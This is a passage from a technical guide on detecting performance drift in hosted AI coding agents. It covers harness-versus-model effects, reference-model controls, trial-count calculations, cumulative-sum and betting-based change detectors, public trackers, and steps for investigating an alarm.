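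The two DeepSeek models provide a real example, with mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode in place of the old and new harness. In mini-SWE-agent, V4-Flash solved 22 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks and V4.1-Flash solved an average of 20.5. In OpenCode, V4-Flash solved 19 and V4.1-Flash solved 27. The interaction, which is the difference between these two changes, is 9.5 tasks, or 21 points. If 13% of tasks flip between reruns, its standard error is about 6.6 points. It is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, though it stands out partly because it is one of the largest such differences in the experiment.

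If the provider has already retired the old model, the evaluator can't run it in the new harness. The stored score $S_{00}$ remains, and the new model can still run in both versions. This gives one way of dividing the total:

$$S_{11} - S_{00} = (S_{10} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{10}) = 3 + 5.$$

If the evaluator had the missing cell, they could also have divided the total change the other way, with −2 points for the harness and +10 for the model. Both divisions are correct, so an evaluator with three cells should say which harness the model effect refers to and make no claim about the interaction. The stored score also comes from an earlier date, so any drift since then counts as part of the model effect.

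Evaluators can easily avoid this by running the old model in each new harness release while the provider still serves it. If the old model has open weights, they can serve it locally or look for another provider, though the serving may then differ.

### A reference model as a control

A reference model is an open-weight model that the evaluator runs on their own machines, with fixed weights and serving software. The evaluator tests it in the frozen harness on the same tasks and days as the hosted model. If its score falls, the cause must be something other than the hosted model.

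Let $m$ be the effect of a change in the served model, and let $d_s$ and $d_r$ be the effects of drift on the served and reference models. Subtracting the reference model's change gives

$$\Delta_s - \Delta_r = (m + d_s) - d_r = m + (d_s - d_r).$$

Suppose a package disappears from its online source and 15 of 500 tasks stop working. If both models used to solve all 15, the served model's score falls from 62% to 59% and the reference model's from 45% to 42%. The corrected change is zero, which is right.

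The correction is exact only if the drift lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. If the reference model had solved only 5 of the 15 tasks, it would lose 1 point, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the other 2 points to the served model. Choosing a reference model of similar ability helps. The evaluator can also check individual tasks. A task that the reference model always solved in March but never solves in June is probably broken, and removing it from both sides of the comparison works better than subtracting averages.

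Harness changes are a bigger problem because they can help one model and hurt another. On Liu and Han's larger task set, moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 1.8 points and lowered Qwen3.8-27B's by 9.2. If an evaluator had used the Qwen model as the reference, the corrected result would have shown an 11-point improvement in a DeepSeek model that hadn't changed. The correction therefore belongs in the frozen series, because in the as-shipped series it can make an unchanged model appear to have changed.

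Subtracting the reference model's change also adds its random variation to the result. If both models have the same flip rate and number of trials, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so detecting the same fall takes twice as many trials of each. If the reference model has four times as many trials as the other model, the standard error grows by only 12%. It may be simpler to chart the reference model separately and subtract its change only when it has clearly moved.

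A reference model can fail for reasons unrelated to the hosted model. With locally served models, Claude Code's way of reusing earlier text made each step take about twice as long, so Liu and Han gave Claude Code a longer time limit. In mini-SWE-agent, 11 of 45 trials in one run of Qwen3.8-27B ended because the history outgrew the context window. A reference model that often hits such limits may be sensitive to small changes in speed or output length that hardly affect the hosted model.

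### How many trials a monitor needs

The formula for comparing paired runs also gives the number of trials needed to detect a fall of a given size. With a flip rate $f$, a fall $\delta$ and 80% detection at the 5% level,

$$n \approx f\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2 = 0.12\left(\frac{2.8}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}045.$$

Each paired trial consists of two attempts at the same task, one before the change and one after. At 50 tasks a day, 1,045 new trials take 21 days. The table shows approximate times for other cases.

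| Fall | 7% flip rate | 12% flip rate | 22% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 27 | 47 | 86 |
| 3 points | 12 | 21 | 38 |
| 5 points | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 10 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These figures assume that the baseline has as many trials as the period after the change. A much longer baseline adds almost no noise to the comparison, which cuts the number of new trials needed nearly in half. For a 3-point fall, the wait could drop from 21 days to about 11. Evaluators should therefore collect baseline trials before they suspect a problem.

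The cost depends heavily on the model and task. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts a complex run of a frontier agent at $5 to $15, so three weeks of monitoring, or 1,045 trials, would cost between about $5,000 and $16,000. But Liu and Han paid about $0.40 per trial for Claude Opus 5.5, even on the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At that price, the same monitoring would cost about $420.

Bhardwaj also calculates that a team checking each scenario separately needs about 100 trials per scenario to detect a 10-point fall with 90% probability, or 5,000 trials for a suite of 50 scenarios. Detecting a 10-point fall in the average over all scenarios with 80% probability takes about 94 paired trials if the flip rate is 12%. The average is enough to spot a general decline, but one scenario can fail completely without the average falling much.

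Bhardwaj's framework returns "inconclusive" when there are too few trials to decide between pass and fail. A monitor needs this third result too, because finding no significant fall after five days at 50 tasks a day does very little to rule out a loss of 3 points.

### The same 50 tasks or different ones

Repeating the same 50 tasks measures the change on those tasks more precisely, but the rest of the benchmark may have changed by a different amount. Suppose an update lowers the success rate by 30 points on one task in ten, which lowers the benchmark's average by 3 points. A random set of 50 tasks contains five affected tasks on average, but about one set in nine contains two or fewer. The score on such a set falls by at most 1.2 points, no matter how many days the tasks are repeated.

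A small fixed set also leaves out entire kinds of work. If it contains only short Python fixes, it can't show a fault that affects long histories or Java projects. Public tasks can become contaminated. Researchers at Princeton say current benchmarks are too static and suggest varying them automatically, for example by renaming fields or adding faults.

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between more tasks and more repeats. The variance of the difference between two agents, each with $r$ trials on the same $n$ tasks, is

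$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{at}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{nr}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{at}$ measures how much the agents' relative strength varies from task to task and $\sigma^2_e$ measures run variation. More repeats reduce only the second term. In Srinivasan's analysis, as Liu and Han report it, the combination of agent and task accounts for 7% to 23% of the variation in outcomes. Take 15%, with a pass rate of 50% and a flip rate of 12%. Then 1,050 trials of each agent give a standard error of about 4.0 points on 50 tasks with 21 repeats, but only 1.8 points on 350 tasks with 3 repeats.

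Spreading trials over more tasks probably helps less when an evaluator compares a model with its own earlier version, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both, but it doesn't make the comparison less precise. A monitor can therefore run 50 tasks a day from a pool of 350 and cover the whole pool each week. The order should be randomly reshuffled each week, because a fixed order would always test the same tasks on the provider's busiest day. Daily scores will vary more because some days' tasks are harder, so the evaluator should compare each task with its own baseline.

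*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) rewrites each task into 20 versions with the same meaning and runs the agent once on each. The paper proves that with a fixed number of runs, one run per version gives the smallest variance. For monitoring, the evaluator should use the same versions before and after a suspected change, or differences between the versions will add noise.

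Some repeats are still necessary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of a task always agreed, one run would be enough, but an evaluator who runs each task once can't tell whether they would. Its method therefore uses part of the budget for repeats to measure the variation.

Once evaluators have measured the variation, they can use it to choose tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) tested giving more of the budget to groups of tasks with more varied outcomes. With this allocation, a quarter of the tasks was enough for some comparisons on SWE-bench Lite at a 10-point margin, and half was enough at a 5-point margin. SWE-bench Verified still needed a large budget.

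Tasks that the agent solves about half the time are the most sensitive to small changes in ability. A few tasks that it always solves are also useful, because repeated failures on one suggest a broken container or tool. If the evaluator picks tasks by their pass rates, the baseline has to come from new runs, because some tasks will have qualified by luck and their pass rates will shift back even if the system hasn't changed.

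### Checking the results every day

Daily tests at the 5% level have the same false-alarm problem as hourly endpoint probes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Li repeated a standard significance test on recent data from streams of judge scores after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

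*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as change-point detection, a field that goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. A detector has to balance how often it raises a false alarm against how long it takes to notice a real change. Page's method, the cumulative-sum chart, adds up small shortfalls until they become too large to ignore. With a baseline score $\mu_0$ and a score $x_t$ on day $t$, the sum is

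$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - x_t) - k).$$

The allowance $k$ is usually half the fall that the evaluator wants to detect. It pulls the sum back towards zero on ordinary days. The alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Here is an invented week with a baseline of 62%, $k = 1.5$ and $h = 16$:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 60 | 56 | 64 | 56 | 54 | 60 | 56 |
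| $C_t$ | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 17.5 |

The scores average 58%. With 50 tasks and a flip rate of 12%, daily scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so no single day's score would be alarming given how many days were checked. The sum still crosses the threshold on day 7. By a standard approximation, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 380 days and detect a 3-point fall after 11 days on average. Detecting a 10-point fall would take two or three days.

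These figures depend on an accurate baseline. If the evaluator sets it one point too high, false alarms come about every 63 days instead of every 380. A baseline from 21 days of 50 tasks has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being at least one point too high. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) similarly criticizes classic methods for often assuming that the distribution before the change is known or has a simple form. Scores also vary from day to day for reasons other than chance in individual trials, such as a busy endpoint, so the evaluator should calculate the standard deviation from the daily scores.

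The e-values used to monitor endpoints give an always-valid test, whose false-alarm limit holds however often the evaluator checks the results. For coding scores, the test can work like a bet on which way tasks flip. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and pairs each new trial with an unused baseline trial of the same task. A flip from solved to unsolved multiplies the stake by 1.25, and the reverse flip multiplies it by 0.75. If nothing has changed, the two flips are equally likely and the stake doesn't grow on average, so the evaluator can again raise the alarm at 20.

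If the score falls by 3 points and 12% of tasks flip, 62.5% of the flips are losses. The stake then takes about 95 flips to reach 20, or 16 days at 50 tasks a day. But if the score holds steady for the first two months, the stake shrinks to less than a hundred-thousandth of its starting value, and a later fall would take about two extra months to detect.

Starting a new bet every day solves this. The evaluator adds up all the stakes and raises the alarm when the total reaches 365. If nothing has changed, the average wait for a false alarm is at least a year. The method resembles a cumulative-sum chart and has a similar kind of false-alarm guarantee, but it doesn't need an exact baseline value. It is slower than the chart, and this version uses one baseline trial for every new trial.

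Li found that a carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the cumulative-sum chart, caught one real change in a judge only 8% of the time. That result comes from one calibration on judge scores, so it doesn't show that such charts work badly for pass rates. A cumulative-sum chart with a long baseline is probably good enough for a small team, if the team treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

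### Public trackers

MarginLab, which says it has no affiliation with the companies that make the models, runs a daily tracker of Claude Code. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's report on its 2025 serving faults prompted the project. The tracker always uses the newest Claude Code release and the best available model, so it measures the product as shipped. It can show that users are getting a worse agent, but not whether the model or the harness caused the decline.

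*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker runs 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks a day. A change is significant if it reaches about 13.8 points for one day (50 trials), 4.8 points for 350 trials or 2.3 points for 1,400. The true change has to be about 1.4 times these thresholds for an 80% chance of detection.

The tracker treats every trial as an independent draw, so its margin of error includes variation between tasks. If it repeats the same 50 tasks and their flip rate is 12%, comparing each task with a long baseline would cut the one-day threshold to about 7 points. A short fault would still be easy to miss. If the verbosity instruction lowered the pass rate on these tasks by 3 points for four days, the weekly average would have fallen by 1.7 points, well below the 4.8-point threshold.

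Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, describes another tracker based on SWE-Bench Pro. It plots the scores like share prices. Each day's bar runs from the previous day's pass rate to that day's, and a line shows the 90% interval. The intervals are helpful, but the bars draw attention to daily changes, which are mostly noise at this scale. If scores vary at random around a constant average, a fall is followed by a rise about two times in three, and a reader could easily mistake the fall and rise for a fault and its repair. A cumulative-sum chart or a weekly average would show a lasting decline more clearly.

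### What to check after an alarm

The cheapest checks come first, because some of them can settle the matter without new trials.

1. **Infrastructure errors.** Count the container failures, API errors, empty replies and timeouts for each day, and recalculate the score without the trials that broke down for reasons unrelated to the agent. Liu and Han exclude such trials but count those that reach a time or output limit. More timeouts can mean that the endpoint has become slower. That is a serving change, and users will notice it too.
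2. **Version logs.** Compare the harness version, image digests, settings and model name in the replies with those from the last normal day. In the frozen series nothing should differ. In the as-shipped series something almost always will. Qwen Code had about 1.5 stable releases a week, so an alarm that takes 11 days will usually have two or three releases in the period before it. A matching date makes a release a suspect but doesn't prove that it caused the fall.
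3. **The reference model.** Check whether its score fell at the same time, and regrade the stored patches. If either has changed, look for a fault in the environment or grader before blaming the provider. The evaluator may have to wait a few days for enough reference trials. Li's monitor has a similar rule, which blames the judge if its alarm comes within a set period after the main one. With a period of 300 observations, the rule correctly identified a stricter judge in 110 of 120 runs.
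4. **The endpoint probe.** Look for a shift in the probe's record around the date of the fall. The probe has to have been running all along, but the one-token probe by Chauvin and colleagues costs very little. A shift, together with a steady reference model, points to the served model or its serving software. A steady probe doesn't rule them out, because it can miss faults that affect only long inputs or a few requests.
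5. **A rerun of the frozen series.** Run new trials and judge the fall from those alone. An alarm tends to follow a run of bad luck, so the data that set it off exaggerate the size of the fall. To confirm a 4-point fall with 80% probability takes about 590 new trials, or about half as many with a very long baseline.

If the frozen series is normal but the as-shipped agent scores lower, the evaluator can search the agent's releases for the change. They run the last good release and the newest one with today's model, then test the release halfway between them and keep halving the range. Twenty releases take about five steps. Each step needs hundreds of trials to detect a fall of a few points, so it makes sense to check token use and tool calls first. In the experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, both more than doubled in some cases without a matching gain in solved tasks. A jump like that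 shows where behaviour changed, but not whether the change did harm.

The rerun has to use the same build and settings as the trials that raised the alarm. For example, an unrelated message-queuing experiment on Anthropic's internal servers at first made it hard to reproduce the bug that deleted old reasoning.
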